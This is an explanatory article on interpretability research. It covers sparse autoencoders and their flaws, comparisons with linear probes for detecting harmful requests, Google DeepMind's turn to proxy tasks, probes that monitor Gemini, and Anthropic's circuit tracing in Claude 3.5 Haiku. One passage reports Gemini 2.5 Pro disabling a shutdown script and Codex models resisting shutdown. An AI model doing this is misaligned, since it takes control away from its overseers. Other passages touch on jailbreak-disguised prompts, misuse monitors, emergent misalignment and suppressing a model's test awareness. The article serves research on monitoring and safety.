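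OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, gave the same figure as "roughly 10x less compute". It also acknowledged that many features were hard to interpret and that the company had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. The paper said that a large fraction of randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet correspond to one clear concept. Both companies were open about these limits in 2024. Anthropic's 65% of variance and OpenAI's 10% of compute measure different things, so they cannot show which dictionary was better.

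### Residue, splitting and absorption

If a reconstruction accounts for 65% of the variance in the model's activations, no feature describes the remaining 35%, which the model still uses. A researcher who explains an answer by listing the active features leaves out whatever that part contributed, and doesn't know what it was.

Larger dictionaries reduce an autoencoder's reconstruction error but may never eliminate it. When Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the error of autoencoders of increasing size, the curves fitted much better if they allowed for some error that remains at any size. They suggested that some of the activation may be unstructured noise, or have a structure that a sum of a few vectors cannot capture. They also found that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. The Anthropic team also suspected that models spread some features across several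 layers, so an autoencoder in the middle of the model would miss the parts that later layers add.

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary divides one feature into several more specific ones. The 1-million-feature dictionary for Claude had one feature for San Francisco, the 4-million version had two, and the 34-million version had eleven. All of these may be useful descriptions at different levels of detail. But the number of features then depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose, so it is unclear what a complete list would contain.

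Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a specific feature partly replaces a general one, which then fails to activate where it should. The loss encourages this. Suppose the arrow for London is (1, 0), the arrow for Hackney is (0, 1), and the model stores a mention of Hackney, which is in London, as (1, 1). With λ at 0.1, activating both features adds 0.2 to the loss. A single feature along (1, 1) has an arrow 1.41 long, so it adds only 0.14, and it reconstructs the activation just as well. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the London feature does not activate when the text is about Hackney. The TopK rule has a similar effect, because using one combined feature instead of two allows another feature to activate.

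The passages that activate the London feature would all be about London, so someone reading them would not notice that other passages about London were missing. Templeton and colleagues measured whether the concept was present when a feature was active, but said they had more difficulty measuring whether the feature was active when the concept was present. The second measurement would reveal absorption. It matters most for safety monitoring, where a feature used to detect deception could miss one kind entirely and still appear accurate if judged only by the cases it flags.

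### Labels that fit only the strongest cases

Templeton and colleagues tested the labels of four features by asking another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 activations of each feature from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations matched their labels well, but weaker ones matched less well. At low strength, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transport infrastructure responded to instructions about which holes to put mechanical parts through. The team had picked these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the results don't show how well labels fit the average feature.

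This may have an innocent explanation. A weak activation might mean that the model is unsure, or that the text is only loosely related to the concept. The autoencoder may also have failed to separate two features, or the label may be slightly wrong. The team was not very worried, because the strongest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. But the label describes the feature at its strongest, so a researcher who finds it weakly active in a new conversation can't assume that the label applies.

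Bad labels can get high scores from automatic methods. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every use of the word "stop" scored well under an existing method, because it included all the cases where the feature responds and the method gave little weight to false positives. Gao and colleagues expected this problem to get worse as dictionaries grew and their features became more specific.

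Two dictionaries for the same model may contain different features, because training starts from random numbers that affect the result. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper on this by Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. One possible explanation is that each run finds a different sample of the model's real features, since every dictionary so far is incomplete. If so, a feature's absence from one dictionary is little evidence that the model lacks it.

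### The sanity checks of 2026

All these defects are hard to measure in a real model because nobody knows its true features. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues reported an experiment on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random vectors in 100 dimensions to serve as the features, and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four recent types of autoencoder, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned feature was above 0.8, where 1 means identical directions.

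In the more realistic version, some arrows appeared thousands of times as often as others. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the arrows, almost all from among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In a simpler version, where every arrow was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. An autoencoder called BatchTopK, which picks the strongest features across a batch of inputs instead of for each input, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 arrows in that version but still accounted for about 67% of the variance.

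We cannot use the artificial data to estimate what share of Claude's or GPT-4's features the 2024 dictionaries found. The experiment included TopK, the type of autoencoder OpenAI used on GPT-4, but not the type Anthropic used. The arrows were also independent of each other, unlike real concepts. But the experiment does show that an autoencoder can reconstruct its data well even when its features are almost completely wrong. TopK's success in the simpler version also shows that the task was possible.

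Korznikov and colleagues then tested sparse autoencoders on real language models. They examined how much worse the results get when part of the autoencoder has learned little or nothing, similar to the tests of saliency maps that replaced a network's weights with random ones. One baseline fixed the decoder's vectors in random directions, and another fixed the encoder's weights at random values. In a third, the decoder's vectors could move, but their cosine similarity to their random starting directions had to stay at 0.8 or above.

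The table gives results for BatchTopK on the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The feature test uses the best single feature to classify texts, for example by sentiment, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test swaps feature values between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". If the edit works, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

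| Autoencoder | Share of variance | Feature test | Editing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Arrows kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Arrows fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The researchers also had a language model write labels for 200 features from each type of autoencoder, then tested whether the labels predicted which passages would activate the features. Labels for the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90, and labels for the one whose feature directions were kept near their random starting values scored 0.88.

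Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does equally well on all of them. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, the trained autoencoders accounted for significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the feature test and 20 of 30 on editing. Each average is based on only three training runs.

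The best-performing baseline is also less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can still change the vector considerably. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, the scores dropped only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.68 on editing and from 0.66 to 0.64 on the feature test. Even at 0.95, a vector can reach a similarity of about 0.3 to a new direction.

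Despite these reservations, the criticism of the tests still holds. An autoencoder with random directions scored 0.69 on the feature test, against 0.72 for a trained one. With over 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. So a developer's report of a feature that picks out some concept means little without a random dictionary for comparison.

### Replies and newer designs

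Korznikov and colleagues repeated the classification test with the best five features instead of one, to address the possible objection that features were never meant to work one at a time and that groups of them may describe a concept together. The best baselines came within 3–8% of the trained autoencoders. They also pointed out that researchers label and steer features one by one, as the Anthropic team did with the Golden Gate Bridge, and that this makes sense only if single features mean something.

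Steering experiments defend sparse autoencoders better than the editing test does. The editing test uses training to choose which combination of features to swap, so it might find one that works even in a random dictionary. Templeton and colleagues changed a single feature that they had already labelled, and got the behaviour that the label predicted. Korznikov and colleagues did not repeat that experiment with random dictionaries. However, successful steering is evidence only for the features someone has steered, and the 2024 study reported at most a few dozen examples out of millions of features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

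Newer architectures have fixed some of the engineering problems. TopK and its successors avoid or reduce shrinkage and reconstruct activations better with the same number of active features. But most of the autoencoders that failed on the artificial data were newer than the ones from 2024. One of them, the Matryoshka autoencoder, arranges features in a hierarchy. It recovered a few more of the moderately frequent arrows but missed some of the most frequent ones. On a separate artificial benchmark with more realistic correlations between concepts, TopK again came closest to the true features and Matryoshka did worst.

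TopK did not keep its advantage on Gemma, where versions with random parts again performed nearly as well as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest training the three random baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure. Researchers can also judge a dictionary without knowing the true features by testing whether it beats simpler tools at a practical task, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to do in 2025.

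## Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and still couldn't tell how well they worked. The team then tested them on a task that matters outside interpretability research, detecting whether a chatbot's user wants help with something harmful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse on this task than ordinary linear probes.

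### Harmful requests in disguise

The experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. For training, the team took harmful prompts from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. It disguised some of the harmful prompts with jailbreaks, such as an instruction to play a character in a coming-of-age show. It also made some dangerous-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the dangerous text contained. A prompt counted as harmful if the user's aim was harmful, whether or not the model would have refused.

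The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts. The most important test used 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and included two jailbreaks not in the training data. It also included new harmless disguises, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

The simplest detector was a linear probe on the residual stream. A second kind of detector used only 1 to 50 features from an autoencoder's dictionary. The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, to check whether it kept the information needed for the task.

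Smith and colleagues expected the linear probe to do best on prompts like those it had trained on. But a probe with thousands of weights can also learn chance patterns in its training data. The researchers assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that the dictionary would have a feature, or a small cluster of features, for each concept. A detector limited to a few such features would be less able to learn chance patterns, so they expected it to do better than the probe on unfamiliar prompts.

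The linear probe instead did better than the detectors built from sparse autoencoder features. The team scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single feature couldn't fit the training prompts. Detectors with about 20 features could, and they did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. One possible reason was that the original autoencoders had not been trained on the model's own replies in a chat. Further training on chats closed only about half the gap.

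Some of the missing information was lost when the autoencoder reconstructed the activations. On familiar prompts, probes trained on the original autoencoder's output scored at most 0.002 below probes trained on the real activations. On unfamiliar prompts they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the autoencoder trained further on chats. A fall from 0.999 to about 0.95 means the probe puts roughly one pair in 20 in the wrong order instead of one in 1,000. Testing only familiar prompts would therefore have missed most of the loss.

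Smith and colleagues were unsure why their prediction had failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary wouldn't help. The autoencoder may have missed some of the right concepts or learned them badly. Or the dictionary may also contain features for incidental patterns in the training data, in which case limiting a detector to a few features wouldn't make it more likely to use the right ones. They guessed that several of these explanations were true. Better autoencoders could address the second problem, but the first would be a problem with the whole approach.

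### One hundred and thirteen more tasks

A single task might happen to suit linear probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence logically followed from another. The two results aren't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects and both projects used Gemma 2 9B, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results on a Llama model from Meta.

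The researchers tested whether adding autoencoders to the usual tools would help. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations, chose the best one using validation examples, and measured its score on separate test examples. They then repeated the procedure with autoencoder probes among the candidates. With plenty of balanced data, autoencoder probes scored best on the validation examples for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen when a probe that scores best on the validation examples does worse on the test examples than the classifier it replaced.

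The researchers had expected this, because plentiful data leaves little room for improvement. They were more hopeful about difficult conditions, where a small set of meaningful features might keep a classifier from making errors. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, and mislabeled up to half of the training examples. Autoencoder probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

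They also tested eight tasks on data that differed from the training data. For instance, they changed the language of a task about spotting the phrase "living room", and in other tasks they replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on this data, as they had in the DeepMind experiment.

Several early successes disappeared when the team looked harder for good baselines. Most of the probes read only the last token of a text. When the team let the autoencoder probes use every token, they beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of the datasets, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use every token, so most of the autoencoders' apparent advantage came from reading more of the text.

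The researchers ran every test at layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which gave the baselines an advantage. A concept that takes many features to express at that layer might need only a few at another. This could account for some of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain such a consistent result.

### Steering toward 500 concepts

Researchers hoped to use features to control models as well as for detection, and the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration had suggested that this might work. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested control on a large scale with two sizes of Gemma 2, at two layers in each. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from lists of autoencoder feature labels. They then had GPT-4o mini write examples of text containing each concept, so that methods that need labelled data could learn it from 144 examples.

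To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions and tried to make it include the concept in its answers. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating lowers it sharply. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but an answer rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. A model that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence would therefore score badly if it stopped answering the question.

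For getting the model to produce a concept, asking for it in the prompt worked best, and fine-tuning (training the model further on examples) came second. For detecting a concept, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and use the difference as a direction. Autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

Every concept on the list came from a feature in the autoencoders' own dictionaries, which helped them because no concept lacked a feature. But some of the features may have had the wrong labels, which would have hurt them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suggest in *Steering LLMs?* that this accounts for much of the failure. When they used labelled examples to choose and relabel the features, the autoencoders came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, on the same benchmark.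 They call this a partial rebuttal, which seems fair, since the result suggests that the dictionaries contained useful directions that the original labels had hidden, but anyone who has labelled examples can also use the simpler methods.

### What autoencoders find that nobody asked for

The DeepMind team's one clear success with autoencoders was accidental. While looking at the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the researchers noticed one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a detector could score well just by checking for a question mark. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison, so the linear probe's near-perfect score was partly due to an autoencoder's help in cleaning the data. Smith and colleagues say they might never have noticed the problem if they had used only linear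 probes, although Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults by checking which ordinary texts a linear probe scored highest.

An autoencoder needs no labelled examples, so a researcher can look through its features for unexpected ones. The best-known example is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a June 2025 study by OpenAI researchers. Other researchers had found that a model trained to write insecure code could become malicious in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The OpenAI team ran an autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations before and after such training and looked for features that had become more active.

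Several of these features seemed to represent kinds of character, and the most important was a "toxic persona". Steering the original model toward it produced malicious answers, and steering a misaligned model away from it improved its answers. The feature's activity also helped predict which models would become misaligned. This suggests that the training had strengthened a character the model could already play, and that writing bad code was one of the things such a character would do. The team also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment.

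Nobody would have thought to build a labelled dataset for a toxic persona before this study, so a linear probe could not have replaced the sparse autoencoder. The steering experiments also make the finding more convincing than a label alone would. But the researchers already knew that these models were misaligned and were looking for the reason. Finding a fault that no one has seen in a model's behaviour is harder, because there is no misbehaving version to compare with a normal one. Now that the persona is known, anyone who wants to monitor it can collect examples and train a probe.

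Marks, an interpretability researcher who discussed the DeepMind results with the team, doubted that much could be learned about autoencoders from them. He argued that even if a dictionary listed every concept in a model perfectly, a classifier restricted to a few entries might still generalise no better than a linear probe. In his view, the experiment instead tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few understandable concepts. He thought a fairer test would let people choose the classifier's features based on their understanding of them. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using a language model instead of a person to rank eight features by relevance. Keeping only the top feature raised the score on unfamiliar data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another.

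Marks also thought that discovering unexpected problems made up only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. He put more weight on cases where researchers know what is wrong but cannot collect data that isolates it. In one experiment, he and his colleagues used autoencoder features to remove the influence of gender from a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They did this without any examples in which gender failed to predict profession. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that this made his result less impressive, but maintained that no such shortcut would exist in harder cases of the same kind.

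A member of the DeepMind team replied that its change of mind was based on more than one experiment. Other attempts to use autoencoders had also failed, and researchers knew of more defects, such as absorption and missing features. The team member argued that good uses should have been easier to find if the method were as good as people had hoped. This argument is stronger than one based on a single experiment, because each negative result would need a different excuse. The team stopped prioritizing fundamental research on autoencoders but kept them as a tool. The newsletter version of Hendrycks and Hiscott's article therefore overstated the March decision by describing it as the company's retreat from mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

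### The pragmatic turn

A broader retreat came in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had dropped completely reverse-engineering neural networks as its guiding goal. The team would instead work on problems that seemed important for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. It answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether this amounted to giving up, and explained that it had given up the method but not the aim of safety.

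The team's main lesson from its work on autoencoders was that it had measured the wrong thing. For months it had tried to reduce reconstruction error while keeping the number of active features low. Eliminating the error would have been very useful, but nobody knew how useful it was to reduce a large error slightly. The team learned much more by testing whether autoencoders helped with a task.

The team now wants each project to have a "proxy task", something researchers can measure on today's models to judge whether they are getting closer to a goal for future ones. If the goal is to find hidden aims in powerful models, the proxy task might be to train a model with a secret aim and see whether other researchers can discover it. Understanding can also count as a task if it yields a prediction that could turn out false. Researchers may begin by following their curiosity, but the team suggests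 stopping after about two weeks to look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found.

It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including methods that don't look inside the model. The team did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a shutdown script so that it could keep solving maths problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but after reading the model's chain of thought, the researchers hypothesised that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over the maths, the model complied every time, so they didn't need to study its activations. The explanation may not cover every model, because the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

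Google DeepMind gave several reasons for expecting less from attempts to fully reverse-engineer models. Two familiar ones were that models may spread features over many layers, and that other parts of a model may compensate when researchers remove one. Recent models also write long chains of thought and use tools, which makes the computation behind an answer far longer. Larger autoencoders kept capturing new concepts in what smaller ones had left unexplained, so the error was not just noise. The team said complete understanding should be one of several goals, but did not say that others should stop pursuing it.

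The team still recommends sparse autoencoders for discovery. In one project, researchers studying why models make things up came across features that seemed to respond to whether the model knew anything about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make a model invent facts about something unfamiliar, or claim not to know the answer to an easy question. The team also mentions an exception to its negative results on classification. Nguyen and colleagues found that autoencoders seemed better for detecting personal information, although other methods did better on English-only data.

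In the same month, the team released Gemma Scope 2, a large set of autoencoders and related tools for Google's Gemma 3 models. It covers every layer of models with up to 27 billion weights and includes versions for chat models, which the first Gemma Scope had served poorly. Google DeepMind called it the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. The team said it had moved away from fundamental research on such tools but hoped others would find them useful. The new autoencoders use the Matryoshka design. The team had praised this design in March for reducing absorption, but it later came last on one of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial benchmarks.

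### Objections to the turn

Some critics thought the team was applying the wrong standard to science. One reader asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance how their theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Another replied that the great majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that such work could make the difference between catastrophe and safety. The disagreement is partly about how hard AI safety is, since someone who thinks it requires a deep theory of intelligence will see little value in a series of measurable steps.

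*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares interpretability with glassmaking in Venice around 1600, when the craftsmen were busy making spectacles, a practical and enormously valuable job. Galileo used the same glass to build a telescope, pointed it at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and found moons around Jupiter. Bau believes that AI offers a similar chance to learn what thinking is. A reader objected that Galileo was hardly looking at random, since he had long been interested in whether the Earth moved around the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story is easier to reconcile with the DeepMind team's advice, because Galileo had a question that his observations could help settle.

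The DeepMind team's favourite example gives the critics better support. The team's document opens with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers used a simple steering vector to suppress the model's awareness that it was being tested. Autoencoders had done no better. But the project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, who led the work, told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help before then. The team thinks his group can work this way because it has good judgment and early access to new models, where there is plenty to find. That may be true, but it makes the example weak evidence for choosing the task first.

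*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply published four days after the DeepMind document, defends the goal of full understanding. It compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing messages as it runs, which gives a partial and possibly misleading picture, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which shows what is happening. The essay also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works. It rejects the claim that progress toward full understanding can't be measured, because researchers can replace part of a model with their explanation of it and see how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind.

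The essay takes that zero as a sign that the field has room to improve, though a sceptic could as easily conclude that the goal is out of reach. One commenter repeated the objection that a model is too detailed for anyone to hold in mind, and added that an answer about one part holds only if nothing in the rest of the model interferes with it. He saw little reason to call the goal ambitious rather than pragmatic if it is only to get more reliable answers than other methods give. He still wanted the research to continue, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

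*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly supports the shift to proxy tasks, warns that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy, the more likely it is to diverge from the goal it stands for. The DeepMind team had made the same point with the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made of explicit lies but miss a model that deceives more carefully. Another reader worried that even realistic problems in current models may be poor guides to those in more capable ones. Making a model continue from an opening such as "My secret plan is" can reveal what it would otherwise hide, but a more capable model may learn to recognise the technique. The reader suggested training models to resist it now, so that researchers can see which methods still work.

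### Linear probes in everyday use

Smith and colleagues were as surprised by how well the linear probe performed as by how poorly the autoencoders did, and they expected that companies could already use probes as monitors that need little computing power. Google has since used probes to monitor for misuse in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described the work behind these probes in January 2026. The researchers concentrated on requests for help with cyberattacks.

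They first found that existing probes performed poorly when real use differed from the training data, especially when the probes were trained on short prompts and then used on very long ones. If a probe averages its readings over all the tokens, 100 suspicious tokens make up half of a 200-token prompt but only a thousandth of a 100,000-token one. Taking the highest reading avoids this dilution, but every additional harmless token is another chance for a false alarm. The 0.999 result in the 2025 experiment came from a test with new jailbreaks, which did not show how a probe would handle a whole codebase pasted into a chat.

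New ways of combining the readings helped with long prompts. To make the probes reliable across long conversations, jailbreaks and attacks that adapt to the defence, the team also needed more varied training data. The best balance of cost and accuracy came from the kind of arrangement Nanda had recommended, in which a probe checks everything and a language model reads only the uncertain cases. Because the probes are meant to detect something rare, they could still raise many false alarms even with a near-perfect AUROC score.

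Marks would not count any of this as interpretability. He argues that if people use a probe only to sort inputs and nobody examines the direction it has learned, it is an ordinary classifier applied to activations. The DeepMind team makes a similar distinction and classifies such work as "model internals". A probe in Gemini can flag a request for help with a cyberattack without anyone learning how Gemini represents the request or would have responded to it.

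## Tracing single answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to its answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on a way to trace those steps, one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and reports tests of it, mostly on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Each trace produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others. The researchers draw the graph from a substitute for the model, so the graph's value depends on how closely the substitute matches the original.

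### Building the substitute

Polysemantic MLP neurons are poor units for a diagram, so the researchers replace the MLPs with a transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reproduces its own input, a transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, again using a few features from a large dictionary. It can therefore stand in for a step of the computation.

Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(k) is the residual stream at layer k, the activations of the features at that layer are

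a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) x(k))

where E(k) is a table of learned weights and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The prediction for the MLP in layer L adds up contributions from every layer so far:

ŷ(L) = D(1→L) a(1) + D(2→L) a(2) + … + D(L→L) a(L)

Each D is another table of learned weights. As with a sparse autoencoder, training balances reconstruction error against a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

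Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. Errors in one layer affect the next and can grow. The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, in a test that left out easy tokens, defined as those the original predicted with at least 80% confidence. The 50% figure doesn't apply to Haiku, whose transcoder had almost twice the reconstruction error of the 18-layer model's.

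A substitute that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from earlier ones. They also record the transcoder's error at every layer and position. Then they freeze the attention patterns, along with some rescaling factors, and add the errors back as constants. The result, called a local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

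### From influences to a graph

Once attention is frozen, the direct influence of feature s on feature t is a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the first feature, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the second, summed over all direct routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention. A feature becomes active if the sum of the influences on it passes its threshold. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 from a Texas feature, 2 from a feature for capitals and −1 from everything else, for a total of 4. If the threshold is 2, the Texas feature was necessary, because the total without it would be 1.

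The graph also has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the possible next tokens and the transcoder's errors. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers have to prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the influences and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If A is now the table of these values, A² gives the influence along two-step routes and A³ along three-step routes. The influence along routes of every length is

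B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the answer. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one connection in 500, but a pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

People then label the features and group those with similar roles into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, argue that substitutes of this kind bring in outside abstractions that people can mistake for the model's own. This worry is reasonable because, in Ameisen and colleagues' graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the group that represents him includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".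 The researchers included it because it had a similar role on that prompt. For the Haiku study, they settled the labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust the groups to suit the results.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities.

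The graph shows a two-step route from Dallas to "Austin" working alongside a direct one. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together activate a group that promotes "Austin". In the direct route, Dallas features connect straight to "Austin".

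Lindsey and colleagues tested this in Haiku itself by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their original values. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group weakened but the group for naming a capital barely changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, Haiku continued with words that weren't names of capitals.

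In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced "Dallas" in the prompt with "Oakland" and found a group of California features in place of the Texas group. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned only Dallas, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced this answer. Haiku must have used something that represented the state. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, although some needed a stronger intervention.

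These experiments only partly confirm the graph. The researchers kept attention frozen during the interventions, so a feature's direct effect on the next one was almost certain to match the graph, because both depend on the same fixed connections. The effects further along, and especially the change in the answer, are more informative. Setting a feature to zero was often too weak to change the output, so the researchers used negative values. They suspect their features capture only part of each mechanism.

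### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds two-digit numbers by several routes at once. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", some features estimate the sum at roughly 92. Others work out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair, which promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the estimate and the last digit give 95.

The model needs an intermediate lookup step because no feature can recognise a sum directly from the two digits. The input to a feature is the sum of a separate contribution from each digit. A feature that detected sums equal to 5 would have to respond to both 1+4 and 2+3. The same four contributions also make up the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If the inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 are both above the feature's threshold, the input for 1+3 or 2+4 must be too, so the feature would also respond to a pair that doesn't add up to 5.

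When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9+9=18. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have produced 92, since 6+6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. These interventions are better evidence that Haiku computes the size and last digit separately than they are for an exact account of how it computes either.

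Haiku also uses the 6-and-9 feature outside arithmetic problems. The feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature has the same function in different contexts.

When Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced how it had produced 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before, with one set estimating the size and another finding the last digit. Their explanation is that Haiku learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition separately. The description could therefore be wrong without any intention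 to mislead. The graph is incomplete, so it can't rule out a carrying step in the unexplained part, but the interventions show that the routes in the graph contribute to the answer. One sum is little evidence about whether models' written reasoning is faithful in general.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues value the graphs largely as a source of hypotheses, and they expect these hypotheses to become harder to guess as models improve. When Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", they expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of the second line. The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Haiku began that line. In a test on 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" just before the second line, and Haiku ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words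 in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

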